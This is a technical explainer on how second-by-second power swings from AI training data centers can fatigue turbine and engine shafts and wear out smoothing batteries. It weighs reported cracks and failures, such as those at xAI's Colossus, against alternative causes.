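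That limit turned out to be conservative. Meta's engineers checked the power supplies' built-in meters against an oscilloscope and sensors at the electrical panels, and found that the meters were overstating consumption. The company's plans also left an average of about 160 kilowatts unused at each main switchboard, or roughly 100 watts per GPU, although 13% of the switchboards had less than 50 kilowatts to spare. Meta raised the limit to 1,020 watts, which improved performance by about 2–3%.

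Unused capacity of this kind seems common enough to support a product, since Nvidia offers software to reclaim rack power that fixed budgets leave unused.

Meta could hardly have raised the limit if its site regularly ran far over capacity for seconds at a time. But its results can't rule out millisecond peaks, because the rack meters average power over one second and the engineers sampled it every three seconds when they tested the new limit. A 50% overshoot lasting 5 milliseconds would raise a one-second reading by 0.25%.

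Such a peak would not trip a circuit breaker either. According to Ardestani and colleagues, a main switchboard can carry 1.2 times its rated limit for about 45 seconds and twice the limit for about 30 seconds. Meta's control software also does not respond to very short peaks, because it averages power over seven seconds. It starts slowing the GPUs when a piece of equipment approaches 97% of its limit. A site could therefore exceed its capacity for a few milliseconds many times a day without its operator noticing.

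The paper does report one slow kind of overshoot. In summer, the cooling equipment at one switchboard sometimes used more power than Meta had planned for. Those figures are for the minute of highest power use each day, not a split second.

The same paper contains a number very close to Baglino's. Meta budgeted 49.2 kilowatts for each 36-GPU rack, assuming that the components would rarely all peak together. If they did, Meta estimated, a rack would draw 72.1 kilowatts, or 47% more. In principle, a site planned around the lower figure could exceed its capacity by nearly half if every component peaked at once. Meta did not observe this theoretical worst case.

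Whether a surge exceeds a site's design capacity depends partly on how much of the peak demand its designers chose to plan for. A more cautious operator could have sized the site for 72.1 kilowatts per rack, which would have kept the same surge within capacity. Nvidia says facilities used to need enough capacity for their maximum instantaneous demand.

Baglino's claim is therefore well supported for a GPU over a few milliseconds, and plausible for a rack whose power supplies store little energy. For a whole site, it is possible, but these studies contain no measurement that supports it, and a 50% overshoot lasting a full second would exceed the GPUs' one-second limits.

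### Half the load, every few seconds

Shannon Miller's claim that half of a one-gigawatt site can flicker on and off is easier to support, because it concerns drops in demand. Suppose a site uses one gigawatt while its GPUs compute and 500 megawatts while they exchange results. If they compute 80% of the time, the site averages 900 megawatts. Demand falls 400 megawatts below that average during each exchange, then rises to 100 megawatts above it, without ever exceeding the site's design capacity.

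The timing fits the Uptime Institute's report of large step changes every few seconds during training. The drops are also much more likely than the millisecond peaks to reach the meter, because when a pause lasts a second, it makes little difference that some GPUs stop a few milliseconds before others. The 65 joules stored in Nvidia's newest power supplies can't smooth out a pause that long, and a conventional UPS normally passes the drop on. Nvidia's tuning guide for the GB200 states that large synchronized swings cause failures in UPS systems, in transformers and at the utility, but it gives no examples.

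The depth of the drops is less certain. Meta's 83,000 GPUs would fill about 2,300 racks, with a combined power budget of 113 megawatts. If demand from all the racks fell by 80%, as in the rack that Jensen and colleagues describe, the site's demand would drop by about 91 megawatts, or 60% of its capacity. If only the GPUs' power fell, and only to the 60–70% of peak given in *AI Load Dynamics*, the drop would be 24 to 32 megawatts, or about a fifth of capacity at most.

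Half is toward the top of that range, so Miller's figure best suits a site running one large training job whose power use drops sharply during pauses.

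## How could power swings crack turbines and break engines?

A generator becomes harder to turn when it delivers more electricity. Each power swing therefore changes the twisting force on the shaft between the generator and its turbine or engine. A shaft easily withstands one such change, but millions can start a crack. Swings at certain frequencies also strain the shaft far more than other swings of the same size. This kind of damage occurred at large power plants more than 50 years ago. There is good evidence of the strain at AI data centers, but public reports of broken machines are few and give little detail.

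### How a change in load twists the shaft

The current in a generator's fixed coils creates a magnetic pull on the rotor, and the turbine has to overcome that pull to keep the rotor turning. Engineers call the turning force torque and measure it in newton-metres:

torque = power ÷ angular speed

On a shaft turning at 3,600 revolutions per minute (377 radians per second), a 10-megawatt change in load changes the torque by about 26.5 kilonewton-metres, roughly the torque from hanging 2.7 tonnes at the end of a one-metre horizontal lever. At 1,800 revolutions per minute, the change would be twice as large, because a slower shaft needs more torque to carry the same power.

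The magnetic pull changes almost at once, while the turbine keeps pushing as hard as before until its governor adjusts the fuel. The torques at the two ends of the shaft no longer match, so the shaft twists. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DC-TORQ*, a study by Dartmouth College and New England's grid operator, treat each section of a shaft as a stiff spring:

torque in a section = stiffness × difference in angle between its two ends

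If the stiffness is 5 million newton-metres per radian, 26.5 kilonewton-metres twists the section by only 0.3 degrees. The stress depends heavily on thickness. At the surface of a solid round shaft of radius R, it is:

stress = (2 × torque) ÷ (π × R³)

The same torque creates a stress of about 17 megapascals in a shaft 20 centimetres across and 135 megapascals in one 10 centimetres across. Cracks therefore tend to start where a shaft narrows, or at a groove or sharp corner that concentrates the stress.

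A single sudden change in power has to be very large to damage a turbine. *Limiting the Impact of AI Data Centers on Fatigue Life* (Hossain, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026), the Tesla-funded study from Pennsylvania State University, cites a recommendation on this from a working group of the engineering society IEEE. The working group considers a sudden change of less than half a generator's rating safe for the turbine if the cause is an isolated switching event on the grid. Power swings from AI training can be much smaller than that and still do damage because they happen repeatedly.

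### Resonance

The rotors at the two ends of a shaft can twist back and forth against each other, which engineers call torsional vibration. Like a swing in a playground, the system has a natural frequency. For two rotors with moments of inertia J₁ and J₂, joined by a shaft of stiffness K, it is:

natural frequency = (1 ÷ 2π) × √(K × (1 ÷ J₁ + 1 ÷ J₂))

Rotors with moments of inertia of 500 and 1,000 kilogram-square-metres on the shaft described above would naturally vibrate at about 19.5 hertz. *Assessing Risks of Hydro-Generator Shaft Fatigue from Data Center Load Oscillations* (Chatterjee, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of two-rotor model for hydroelectric machines. A large steam turbine has several rotors in a row, so it has several natural frequencies, generally between 5 and 55 hertz.

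If the load swings at one of these frequencies, each push arrives in time with the vibration and adds to it. This is resonance. The vibration grows until friction and other losses remove as much energy per cycle as the load puts in. For a single rotor on a spring, the twist then exceeds the twist from a slow push of the same size by a factor of:

amplification ≈ 1 ÷ (2ζ)

The damping ratio, ζ, describes how quickly the vibration dies away. Damping of 1% gives an amplification of 50. Turbine shafts often have far less damping. Hossain and colleagues report that shaft vibrations take 4 to 30 seconds to fade to about a third of their original size, which at 20 hertz corresponds to an amplification of roughly 250 to 1,900.

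Real machines are affected less than the formula implies, because the load acts on only one of several rotors and no single section takes the whole effect. *Data Center Load Fluctuations and Impact on Generation* (Arritt, Prescott and Chitic-Foldi, 2026) presents calculations for two large grid generators. The three researchers work at the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the power industry. The table gives the results for a swing equal to 4% of each generator's rating. A megavolt-ampere (MVA), the usual unit for such ratings, is roughly a megawatt.

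| Generator | Frequency of the swing | Resulting torque on the shaft, as a share of rated torque |
|---|---|---|
| 892 MVA, thermal plant | 15.71 hertz (a natural frequency) | 104% |
| 892 MVA, thermal plant | 6 hertz | 4% |
| 1,500 MVA, nuclear plant | 15.83 hertz (a natural frequency) | 48% |
| 1,500 MVA, nuclear plant | 6 hertz | 4% |

In the thermal plant, resonance multiplied the torque by 26. When Arritt and colleagues assumed 1% damping, the factor was 16, about a third of what the simple formula gives. They warn that damping is often poorly documented, so it is hard to set a firm safe limit at a natural frequency.

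Most of the power variation in a training job lies between 0.2 and 3 hertz, well below these natural frequencies. But Siemens Energy's *Impact of the AI datacenter on the nearby generation plant* (2025) points out that an abrupt jump in load also contains much faster waves. If each step of the 70-megawatt job from earlier lasts 1.97 seconds, with computation taking up 80% of it, the 31st wave in the job's power pattern falls at 15.71 hertz, with an amplitude of about 0.85 megawatts. Multiplied by 26, that wave would strain the thermal plant's shaft as much as a 22-megawatt swing at a harmless frequency.

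That calculation assumes that the load jumps instantly and every step takes the same time. If each jump took 50 milliseconds, the wave would be only a quarter as strong. Variation in step length matters even more, because a vibration that takes four seconds to fade responds strongly only within about 0.04 hertz of its natural frequency, and a 1% change in step length would shift the wave's frequency by 0.16 hertz. A job with irregular steps is therefore unlikely to keep a shaft in resonance through such a high multiple of its step frequency.

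A sudden change in torque twists a lightly damped shaft to nearly twice the angle that the same change would produce if applied slowly, and the shaft then vibrates around its new position. If the torque jumps again two seconds later, much of that vibration remains.

Some of this is visible in real equipment. Tang and colleagues cite a measured 23-hertz event when discussing oscillations linked to large electronic loads. Shah's *Data Center Power System Architectures and Modeling Considerations* lists a shaft-twisting test by the National Laboratory of the Rockies on a 2.5 MVA generator.

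### Fatigue

Repeated stress can crack metal even if the metal would survive the same stress once. Engineers measure how many cycles metal samples last at each level of stress and plot the results on an S-N curve. Many steels have an endurance limit, a stress below which they last practically forever.

Palmgren and Miner's rule, usually called Miner's rule, adds up the damage from cycles of different sizes:

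D = Σ (nᵢ ÷ Nᵢ)

nᵢ is the number of cycles at one level of stress, and Nᵢ is the number that would break the part at that level. The rule predicts failure when D reaches 1. Suppose a shaft can survive 10 million small cycles or 1 million larger ones. After 6 million small cycles and 300,000 larger ones, D is 0.6 + 0.3, or 0.9, and the shaft has a tenth of its life left. The rule is approximate, partly because it ignores the order of the cycles.

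One swing a second is 31.5 million cycles a year. At that rate, the shaft in this example would use up its 10 million small cycles in 116 days. Resonance causes more severe stress and adds cycles much faster. A shaft vibrating at 15.71 hertz completes a million cycles in less than 18 hours. If the stress stays below the endurance limit, the number of swings hardly matters, so whether power swings shorten a machine's life depends mostly on how large the stress is.

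High output reduces the swings a machine can tolerate, because its shaft is already under a steady twist. Hossain and colleagues allowed for this when they calculated how much two large generators' output could oscillate without using up any fatigue life. The limits were 1.17% and 1.02% of the machines' ratings at the worst frequency. Siemens Energy, which makes turbines and also sells equipment to absorb swings, suggests keeping swings below 1–2% at the generator, depending on the shaft.

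In another simulation, Hossain and colleagues connected twelve data centers to a model grid and let each one's power draw swing by as much as would have been safe if it were the only one. Together they put about 56 megawatts of oscillation on one generator whose limit was about 19. Using Miner's rule, the researchers predicted that its shaft would break. They had chosen a swing frequency that matched one of that generator's natural frequencies, so the result is a worst case.

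The same mechanical process has broken grid equipment before, though no data center was involved. Shafts at the Mohave power plant in southern Nevada failed in 1970 and again in 1971 after an electrical resonance in the transmission system set off torsional vibration.

### Why islanded sites suffer most

On a large grid, many generators share each swing. In Arritt and colleagues' examples, the thermal unit received 25% of the change in the data center's load and the nuclear unit received 57%. According to Siemens Energy, a generator on a weak grid can receive two to three times as much of the swing as it would on a strong one. When a site operates without a grid connection, its own generators receive the whole swing unless batteries or other equipment absorb some of it.

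The swings are also large compared with the machines. If fifteen 16.5-megawatt turbines share a 10-megawatt swing equally, each one receives 4% of its rating, the same share as in EPRI's examples and about four times the limits that Hossain and colleagues calculated. Small turbines have different shafts from large steam units, so this doesn't show that they would break, but a site would need to know its turbines' natural frequencies before calling the swing safe.

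An island's frequency moves more too. For a 20-megawatt step on a 60-hertz island with 100 MVA of generators and an inertia constant of three seconds, the formula introduced earlier gives:

(20 × 60) ÷ (2 × 3 × 100) = 2 hertz per second

The longer a load step lasts, the further the frequency moves. A step that lasts an eighth of a second shifts the frequency by 0.25 hertz, and one that lasts a full second shifts it by 2 hertz if no governor or battery responds. Fast swings therefore mainly endanger the shaft, while slower ones also make the whole machine speed up and slow down.

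Changes in speed can damage turbine blades. Each blade passes through regions of higher and lower pressure as it turns, which makes it vibrate at multiples of the rotation speed. Designers keep those frequencies away from the blade's own natural frequencies, but a change in speed can bring them closer. For this reason, Hossain and colleagues used turbine makers' data to set a limit of 1.5 hertz. The 20-megawatt step would reach that limit in three-quarters of a second.

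A generator may shut itself down before then. If one of five equal generators on the 100 MVA island trips while the site is using 80 megawatts, the other four must each go from 16 megawatts to 20, their full rating. With less spinning mass left, the next 20-megawatt step would change the frequency at 2.5 hertz per second. *Stability and Operation Considerations for an Off Grid Data Center* (Acharya, 2025), a presentation from the turbine maker GE Vernova, lists frequency excursions, generator trips and shaft fatigue as risks of fast load changes at such sites. Acharya adds that a data center's reliability requirements make it hard to stabilize the frequency by cutting off some of the load.

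According to the same presentation, a UPS can trip a generator by suddenly disconnecting a large load and moving it onto batteries, even at a site whose normal demand is steady.

### Heat and low load

Repeated heating and cooling can also crack gas turbines. When the governor cuts the fuel, the gas flowing over the blades and combustor cools, and the surface of the metal contracts before the inside does. A 50-degree difference within a nickel-alloy part can create a stress of around 100 megapascals. Enough of these cycles can crack the hottest parts of the turbine, even if the shaft is undamaged.

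One-second swings are mostly too quick to cause thermal cycling, because the fuel supply cannot follow them. The 200-megawatt turbine that Jensen and colleagues describe would change its output by only half a megawatt in that time. Longer swings, such as those from slow checkpoints, crashes and the start or end of a job, are more likely to cause it. The table matches the three frequency ranges in Siemens Energy's presentation to the training events that can produce them.

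| Frequency of load changes | Risk to a nearby generator | Possible causes in training |
|---|---|---|
| 5–55 hertz | Torsional resonance; damage to the shaft and turbine | Sharp jumps between computing and waiting |
| 0.5–5 hertz | Oscillation against the rest of the grid; faulty control | Short training steps |
| Below 0.5 hertz, or several events a day | Mechanical and thermal fatigue | Long steps, checkpoints, crashes, starting and stopping jobs |

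Low demand can also make gas turbines pollute more. Modern turbines limit pollution by mixing the fuel with plenty of air before burning it, which keeps the flame relatively cool. Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, report that this works only above roughly half of the turbine's rated load, or about 35% with upgrades. Below that, the controls add extra pilot fuel or switch to a method in which the fuel and air mix as they burn, and emissions of nitrogen oxides, carbon monoxide and unburned fuel jump.

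Spare capacity makes this more likely. If a site runs six turbines to carry a load that five could handle, each runs at 83% of its rating. If demand halves for long enough that the governors respond, each drops to 42%, which is too low for a turbine without the upgrade. The site may then break its air permit, and every change in how the fuel burns also changes the temperatures inside the combustor.

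### Why piston engines are different

A piston engine produces torque in bursts. Connecting rods turn the crankshaft by pushing on its offset cranks. A four-stroke engine fires each cylinder once every two turns, so a 24-cylinder engine running at 1,500 revolutions per minute fires 300 times a second. Each firing twists and bends the crankshaft slightly, even when the electrical load is steady.

Engine designers must therefore account for torsional vibration from the start. They choose the crankshaft's stiffness to keep its natural frequencies away from those of the strongest firing pulses, and often add a damper at one end and a flexible coupling to the generator. However, a damper designed for the firing pulses may do little to reduce a slow vibration between the engine and the generator.

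The engines' torques are large for their size. Holbrook and colleagues say that OpenAI's planned off-grid campus in Shackelford County, Texas, will use more than 500 engines of 4.25 megawatts each. Producing that output at 1,500 revolutions per minute requires an average torque of about 27 kilonewton-metres per engine, slightly more than a 10-megawatt machine needs at 3,600 revolutions per minute.

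Load changes also affect how the engine burns fuel. When demand rises, the governor adds gas at once, but the turbocharger needs time to deliver more air. Meanwhile, the engine slows down, and the richer mixture may ignite too early or too violently, which engineers call knock. When demand falls, the engine speeds up. GE Vernova states in an infographic that its aeroderivative turbines, which are based on jet engines, have more inertia than piston engines and respond better to sudden changes. The company competes with engine makers for these orders, and the infographic includes no test results for the comparison.

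An engine cannot run with a broken crankshaft, and loose metal can wreck the bearings, connecting rods and engine block. In the 24-cylinder engine, each cylinder fires 12.5 times a second, or 360 million times in a typical year of 8,000 hours. A crankshaft that survives this normally operates below its endurance limit. One power swing a second would add only about 29 million cycles over the same hours, so the number of swings alone cannot explain the break. Either the swings raised the peak stress, through resonance, knock or a worn-out damper, or something else weakened the crankshaft.

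### What the manufacturers designed for

Standard turbine designs allow for some violent events. Arritt and colleagues list short circuits near the generator, a sudden loss of the whole load, and a generator that connects to the grid out of step. Designers expect these events to be rare, so they check that the shaft can survive a limited number of them. They also keep the shaft's natural frequencies away from the grid's frequency and twice that frequency. The standard cases don't include oscillating demand from large customers, which the industry has relied on protective equipment and grid rules to handle.

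Buyers cannot easily fill the gap. Older machines may lack the manufacturer's data and may already have some damage from years of use. For new ones, Arritt and colleagues say that it is "a seller's market" and that the offer may not include a detailed torsional analysis.

The two turbine makers that have published on the subject acknowledge the risk. Siemens Energy warns that unsmoothed loads can cause premature damage, a significantly shorter life, faulty control and frequent unintended shutdowns. Acharya lists fatigue damage to turbine shafts among the main challenges of off-grid data centers. GE Vernova's *AI Data Centers* advises operators to plan for higher momentary loads and for many machines changing their demand together. Both companies sell systems that include a remedy, which gives them a reason to emphasize the risk, but they also have a reason to play down damage to their own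 turbines.

GE Vernova says in an infographic that aeroderivative turbines can start and stop over many days "without maintenance penalties". Starts and stops happen a few times a day at most, so this claim doesn't cover a load that swings every second.

Engine maintenance schedules have a similar gap. Holbrook and colleagues report that Caterpillar's example schedule has a first large overhaul, of the top of the engine, at 20,000 running hours and a complete overhaul at 80,000. Some Jenbacher engines need major work at 60,000 or 80,000 hours. At 8,000 hours a year, the Caterpillar engine would reach its first overhaul after two and a half years. The intervals can vary with how the owner uses the engine, but an hour meter doesn't count power swings, so two engines with the same running hours can have very different amounts of fatigue.

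### The reported failures

Colossus is the only named site with reported damage. One unnamed person told Malik that gas turbines there had developed cracks. Five weeks later, Holbrook and colleagues wrote that demand at Colossus 1, the first of xAI's two Memphis sites, jumped by 10 to 20 megawatts several times a second. They said such swings excite torsional vibration in the shafts and shorten their life. They also said the problem led xAI to install the first phase of 150 megawatts of Tesla batteries.

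The two accounts agree that the swings strained the turbines and that the batteries were a response. But Holbrook and colleagues don't mention cracks, and they give no source for the size of the swings. Their article came later, so it may not be fully independent of Malik's. It supports the claim that Colossus had a serious torsional problem, but the claim that turbines cracked still depends on one person. Neither account quotes Musk or xAI on the subject.

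An earlier Tom's Hardware article, *Musk's Colossus is fully operational with 200,000 GPUs backed by Tesla batteries*, gives the batteries a different purpose. Citing the Greater Memphis Chamber, it reports that they would provide backup during outages and periods of high demand. The batteries could serve both purposes. SemiAnalysis presented them as a way to handle power swings in June 2025, more than a year before anyone publicly mentioned cracks.

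The swings were large for the equipment on site. In a July 2026 letter to Musk, the US congressman Frank Pallone (2026) wrote that Colossus 1 had at least 16 gas turbines by 12 June 2024, with a total capacity of 105 megawatts. A swing of 10 to 20 megawatts would have been 10–19% of that. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile based partly on satellite images, says that the first computers started up in September 2024 and that the site was receiving 150 megawatts from the grid by May 2025. If the turbines ran connected to the grid after that, the grid would have absorbed part of the swings, so the turbines were probably under the most strain in the first months.

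Malik's source doesn't say when the turbines cracked or which part of them cracked. It's also unclear which site the person meant. Colossus 2 had no grid power in May 2026, according to Cleanview, and ran entirely on turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi.

The only source for the British cases is Andrew Cunningham of GeoPura, who told Malik that turbines had cracked at much smaller data centers. He named no site, turbine model or number of failures. The strain on generators depends on the size of the swing relative to their capacity, so the sites' small size doesn't make his claim less plausible. A 5-megawatt swing at a 10-megawatt islanded site is as hard on its generators as a 500-megawatt swing at a one-gigawatt site. But a small British data center that stayed connected to the national grid would have much less of a problem, and Cunningham did not say how these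 sites got their power.

The reports of cracks at Colossus and at the British sites each come from one person. Several people told Malik about the broken cranks, but they may have been describing the same incident. Malik doesn't say how large the engines were, who made them or how long they had been running.

A fourth report comes from Nilanjan Ray Chaudhuri, one of the Penn State researchers behind the fatigue study. He knows the mechanics well, but his account is secondhand. In the Investor's Business Daily excerpts on skybrian-links, he said he had heard of several generator shafts snapping because of these fluctuations, including one on a machine of at least 50 megawatts. That shaft was probably not at Colossus 1, where the permitted turbines produce only about 16.5 megawatts each.

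### Other possible causes

Fast construction is an obvious alternative explanation at Colossus. Cleanview says that xAI switched on the first computers four months after the first mobile generators arrived. If installers align a turbine and its generator even slightly wrong, the shaft bends on every turn. At 3,600 revolutions per minute, that is 5.2 million bends a day, compared with 86,400 cycles a day from one power swing a second. Poor alignment can therefore crack a shaft even when the electrical load is steady.

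Many of the turbines were also rented. According to SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2*, the rental company Solaris Energy Infrastructure had about 240 megawatts of turbines at Colossus 1. A rented machine may arrive with fatigue from earlier jobs. If it stands on a trailer, its supports may also be less rigid than a permanent foundation, which makes it harder to keep the machine well aligned. But a rental company has a strong interest in maintaining machines it wants to rent out again.

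Long running hours explain failures in new equipment less well. Colossus 1 had been operating for about 23 months when Malik's article appeared, which is less than 17,000 hours even if it never stopped. An engine that started on the same day would not yet have reached Caterpillar's 20,000-hour overhaul, let alone the 80,000-hour one. If a crank breaks this early, the cause is probably excessive stress, a defect or a maintenance mistake, unless the engine was already old when it arrived.

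Maintenance may also have gotten worse, because the data-center boom has made skilled workers scarce. Fuel could be another cause. Holbrook and colleagues note that changes in the composition of natural gas can take a machine outside its operating range. In a piston engine, the wrong gas can cause knock even without a power swing. Hot parts of gas turbines commonly develop small cracks in ordinary service, which is one reason operators inspect them regularly. If the cracks at Colossus were of that kind, they might have little to do with the shaft.

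These causes can also combine. Arritt and colleagues describe a crack that ran all the way around the rotor of a 617-megawatt steam turbine. It began at small pits near impurities in the steel, then spread mainly because of torsional oscillation, though the forces of rotation and bending from poor alignment also contributed. Operators noticed a change in the rotor's vibration before it broke apart, but the repair took eight to ten months and cost $270 million in lost generation. The presentation doesn't link this crack to a data center.

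The direction of a crack can help show whether twisting or bending caused it. Pure twisting pulls hardest on a shaft's surface at 45 degrees to its length, so repeated twisting often leaves a spiral crack, while repeated bending usually leaves one that runs straight across. An investigator could compare the crack with the site's power records and the machine's natural frequencies. No one has published even the crack direction for Colossus, the British turbines or the broken cranks.

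## Why would batteries, cooling systems and electrical gear wear out early?

Batteries can take much of the strain off turbines and engines but may then wear out early. Malik reported that batteries installed to smooth demand have sometimes needed replacing within months or even weeks. Villegas-Williamson said data centers in the Middle East, Africa, Europe and the United States have had this problem.

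A simple count of charge cycles gives a small battery a lifetime of only weeks. But experiments suggest that many lithium-ion cells tolerate rapid, shallow cycling far better than the count implies, so a battery that fails that soon was probably too small, too hot or the wrong type. Cooling systems and electrical gear could also wear out early, but hardly any public reports describe specific failures.

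### How battery cells age

A lithium-ion cell charges and discharges by moving lithium ions between two electrodes. *Study on the acoustic emission characteristics and damage mechanism of power batteries* lists the main causes of ageing: the cell loses usable lithium, parts of the electrodes stop working, and its resistance rises. Engineers often treat a cell as worn out when it can hold only 80% of its original charge.

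Ageing depends partly on how much energy passes through the cell. Engineers measure this in full-cycle equivalents:

full-cycle equivalents = total energy discharged ÷ energy the battery can hold

Two half discharges count as one full cycle, and so do a thousand discharges of 0.1%. But the depth of each discharge also affects wear. The electrodes swell and shrink as lithium moves in and out, and deeper cycles make them swell and shrink more, which causes more cracking.

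Heat speeds up the chemical reactions that age a battery cell, and the heat produced by a cell's resistance rises with the square of the current. Engineers describe current relative to a battery's capacity as a C-rate. A current of 1C empties a full battery in an hour, and 12C empties it in five minutes. In *Aging evaluation of high power lithium cells subjected to micro-cycles*, Ceraolo, Lutzemberger and Poli sent repeated pulses through a high-power cell, which warmed to about 4°C above its surroundings at 5C and about 15.5°C above them at 10C.

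Higher resistance also makes an old battery less useful for delivering power quickly. In *Effects of cycling on lithium-ion battery hysteresis and overvoltage*, cells that had gone through 350 cycles had lost 15% of their capacity when discharged at a rate that takes about 25 hours, and 20% at a rate that takes about 40 minutes.

Battery cells age even when unused, and Jensen and colleagues note that they age faster when kept very full or very empty.

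### Backup batteries and storage batteries

A UPS battery only has to cover the few minutes before the generators start, so designers give it little energy storage relative to the power it can deliver. Lyu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing*, say such batteries are not meant for sustained, repeated smoothing. They contrast these batteries with a dedicated battery energy storage system (BESS), which stores more energy and can do more kinds of work.

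Daily cycling does not necessarily wear out a large battery storage system quickly. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) modelled batteries that store solar power to run data centers overnight. In systems that kept the data center running more than 90% of the time, the batteries lost an average of only 11% of their capacity by their planned retirement. The model covers slow daily cycles rather than second-by-second swings.

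Power swings can make a UPS battery cycle even when operators don't intend to use it for smoothing. If demand briefly exceeds what the UPS can draw from its supply, the battery may have to provide the rest. Bizo (2025) warns in *Electrical considerations with large AI compute*, an Uptime Institute briefing, that repeated overloads could reach the battery this way. Gan and Ranganathan also list frequent, unintended triggering of the UPS as a risk that shortens its life. Frequent use can wear out UPS batteries outside AI data centers too. A maintenance bulletin from the US National Institutes of Health, NIH (2024), says constant over-cycling shortens the life of UPS batteries.

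Many UPS systems use lead-acid batteries, which are especially unsuited to smoothing power swings. A smoothing battery has to stay partly charged so that it can absorb power as well as supply it. If a lead-acid battery stays partly charged for long, hard crystals of lead sulfate build up on its plates and reduce its capacity. *AI-Tolerant UPSs*, a trade article in Panel Builder & Systems Integrator, claims that lead-acid batteries handle fast load changes poorly, particularly above 110% load, while lithium-ion batteries can handle them. The article presents equipment from Schneider Electric, which profits if customers replace their old batteries.

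### How a battery could use up its cycles in three weeks

Suppose a battery discharges at 10% of a site's power for half of each day, in short bursts, and recharges during the other half. Each day it delivers:

0.1 × 12 hours = 1.2 hours' worth of full site power

For a battery that could run the whole site for one hour, that is 1.2 full-cycle equivalents a day. A battery that could run it for only five minutes holds one-twelfth as much energy, so the same charging and discharging equals 14.4 full-cycle equivalents a day.

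The table shows how long each battery would take to use up three cycle lives. The first two are manufacturers' ratings for small commercial cells in *Effects of cycling on lithium-ion battery hysteresis and overvoltage*. The third comes from *Aging-Aware Battery Control via Convex Optimization* (2025), in which a simulated large battery lasted 5.6 years at two full cycles a day and 2.75 years at four, or roughly 4,000 cycles in both cases.

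| Cycle life | One-hour battery | Five-minute battery |
|---|---|---|
| 300 full cycles | 250 days | 21 days |
| 1,000 full cycles | 2.3 years | 69 days |
| 4,000 full cycles | 9.1 years | 9 months |

So for a small battery, the simple count gives the "weeks or months" in Malik's article without unusual assumptions. The battery's size relative to the swings matters as much as the quality of its cells.

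Cycle ratings are a rough guide even for deep cycling. *Quantifying the Gap Between Laboratory Battery Test Patterns and Field Duty Profiles* (2026) compared several sets of ageing data. Cells in a NASA dataset fell to 80% of their capacity after about 351 cycles, and cells in a Stanford dataset took about 1,019. In the acoustic-emission study, six cells of the same type had between 80.1% and 88.3% of their original capacity left after 100 cycles. The weakest cell can limit a string of cells connected in series, so a battery may need attention before its average cell wears out.

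### Why shallow cycles usually do less damage

The count treats thousands of tiny discharges as equal to one deep discharge. If the site's power rises and falls every two seconds, the five-minute battery discharges for one second at a time and uses 0.033% of its capacity. It does this 43,200 times a day, which adds up to the 14.4 full-cycle equivalents.

In *Impact of micro-cycles on the lifetime of lithium-ion batteries*, Soto, Berrueta and colleagues (2022) added very shallow cycles, called micro-cycles, to the ordinary charging and discharging of lithium-ion cells. Cells with micro-cycles 0.5% deep lasted nearly 3,000 full-cycle equivalents, while cells with only deep cycles lasted no more than 1,500. When the researchers counted only the deep cycles, both groups aged at a similar rate, so the micro-cycles did almost no extra damage even though they moved a lot of extra energy through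 the cells.

Ceraolo and colleagues tested rapid pulses more directly. Over about nine months, they put a high-power cell through about 200,000 cycles, each using 1.4% of the cell's capacity, with currents that peaked at 10C. That is equivalent to about 2,800 full cycles, yet the cell's capacity was practically unchanged. The five-minute battery in the example would need more than six months to reach that total, at a current of only 1.2C.

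The test was gentler than a training job in other ways. Each one-minute cycle included 40 seconds of rest, and the single cell sat in a chamber at 22°C, whereas cells packed into a battery heat one another. A training job with two-second steps would produce 200,000 swings in less than five days. The result is strong evidence that total energy predicts damage poorly, but it doesn't show how a full-sized battery would fare after hundreds of millions of swings.

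Jensen and colleagues estimated how long the battery in their EasyRider power supply would last. They fed the current from their smoothing tests into an ageing model for lithium iron phosphate, a common type of lithium-ion cell. In the model, the battery took about 60 years to fall to 80% of its capacity with a power trace from H100s, and about a decade with deeper and more frequent swings. They had deliberately made the battery larger than necessary, and smoothing used less than 1% of its capacity at a time.

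The harsher trace charged and discharged that battery at an average of only 0.26C. The five-minute battery in the example works at 1.2C, about 4.6 times that rate. If its wear rose in proportion, it would last a little over two years, which is short for an expensive battery but much longer than three weeks.

Shallow cycling is not always gentler. *Lithium-Ion Battery Degradation* tested cells with silicon in one electrode at 25°C and 40°C. For the same amount of charge passed through them, the cells generally aged faster when cycled between empty and 30% full than when cycled over their whole range. Silicon swells much more than graphite and stores and releases most of its charge when the cell is nearly empty, so the wear from shallow cycles depends on where in the range they fall.

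Irregular use can also be harder on a battery than a steady laboratory pattern. *Performance evaluation of sodium-ion batteries for microgrid and off-grid energy storage applications* tested sodium-ion cells over 500 full-cycle equivalents. Cells on a regular test pattern kept 85.2% of their capacity, while cells on a pattern imitating off-grid use kept 79.8%, and their resistance rose by 74% instead of 39%. One of the lithium-ion datasets in *Quantifying the Gap* shows the opposite, with cells keeping 86.5% of their capacity after an irregular driving pattern and 81.3% after standard cycling. Nováková, Berrueta and colleagues (2026), in *In Depth Battery Aging Analysis*, found that cells with micro-cycles degrade differently from cells under deep cycling, and took aged cells apart to study why.

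None of these experiments used the second-by-second demand of a large AI site. *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026), a review of storage for such sites, says more frequent and irregular cycling is inevitable and lists better lifetime prediction among the unsolved problems.

If the reports of replacement within weeks are accurate, ordinary wear in a suitable lithium-ion battery is therefore an unlikely cause. Lead-acid batteries and poor cooling are more likely causes. The NIH bulletin describes how a battery can overheat when an owner installs a larger UPS without upgrading the air conditioning. A manufacturing defect could also make a battery fail early, as could a control fault that keeps it nearly full or nearly empty.

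Some owners may replace batteries that still work. Ceraolo and colleagues suggest that a battery that only supplies short bursts of power could stay in service until it has lost 40–50% of its capacity. A battery that also provides backup must hold enough energy for an outage, so its owner may have to retire it much sooner. Malik gives no battery types or sizes and does not say what was wrong with the batteries that operators replaced.

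### How power swings reach the cooling system

Heat from the chips takes time to reach the rest of the cooling system. In a liquid-cooled server, coolant flows through cold plates, which are metal blocks pressed against the chips. Equinix's *The Infrastructure Behind AI* (2026) describes two closed loops that carry the heat away. The first runs between the servers and a coolant distribution unit, and the second runs between that unit and the chiller. Heat passes from one loop to the other through thin metal plates that keep the coolants separate.

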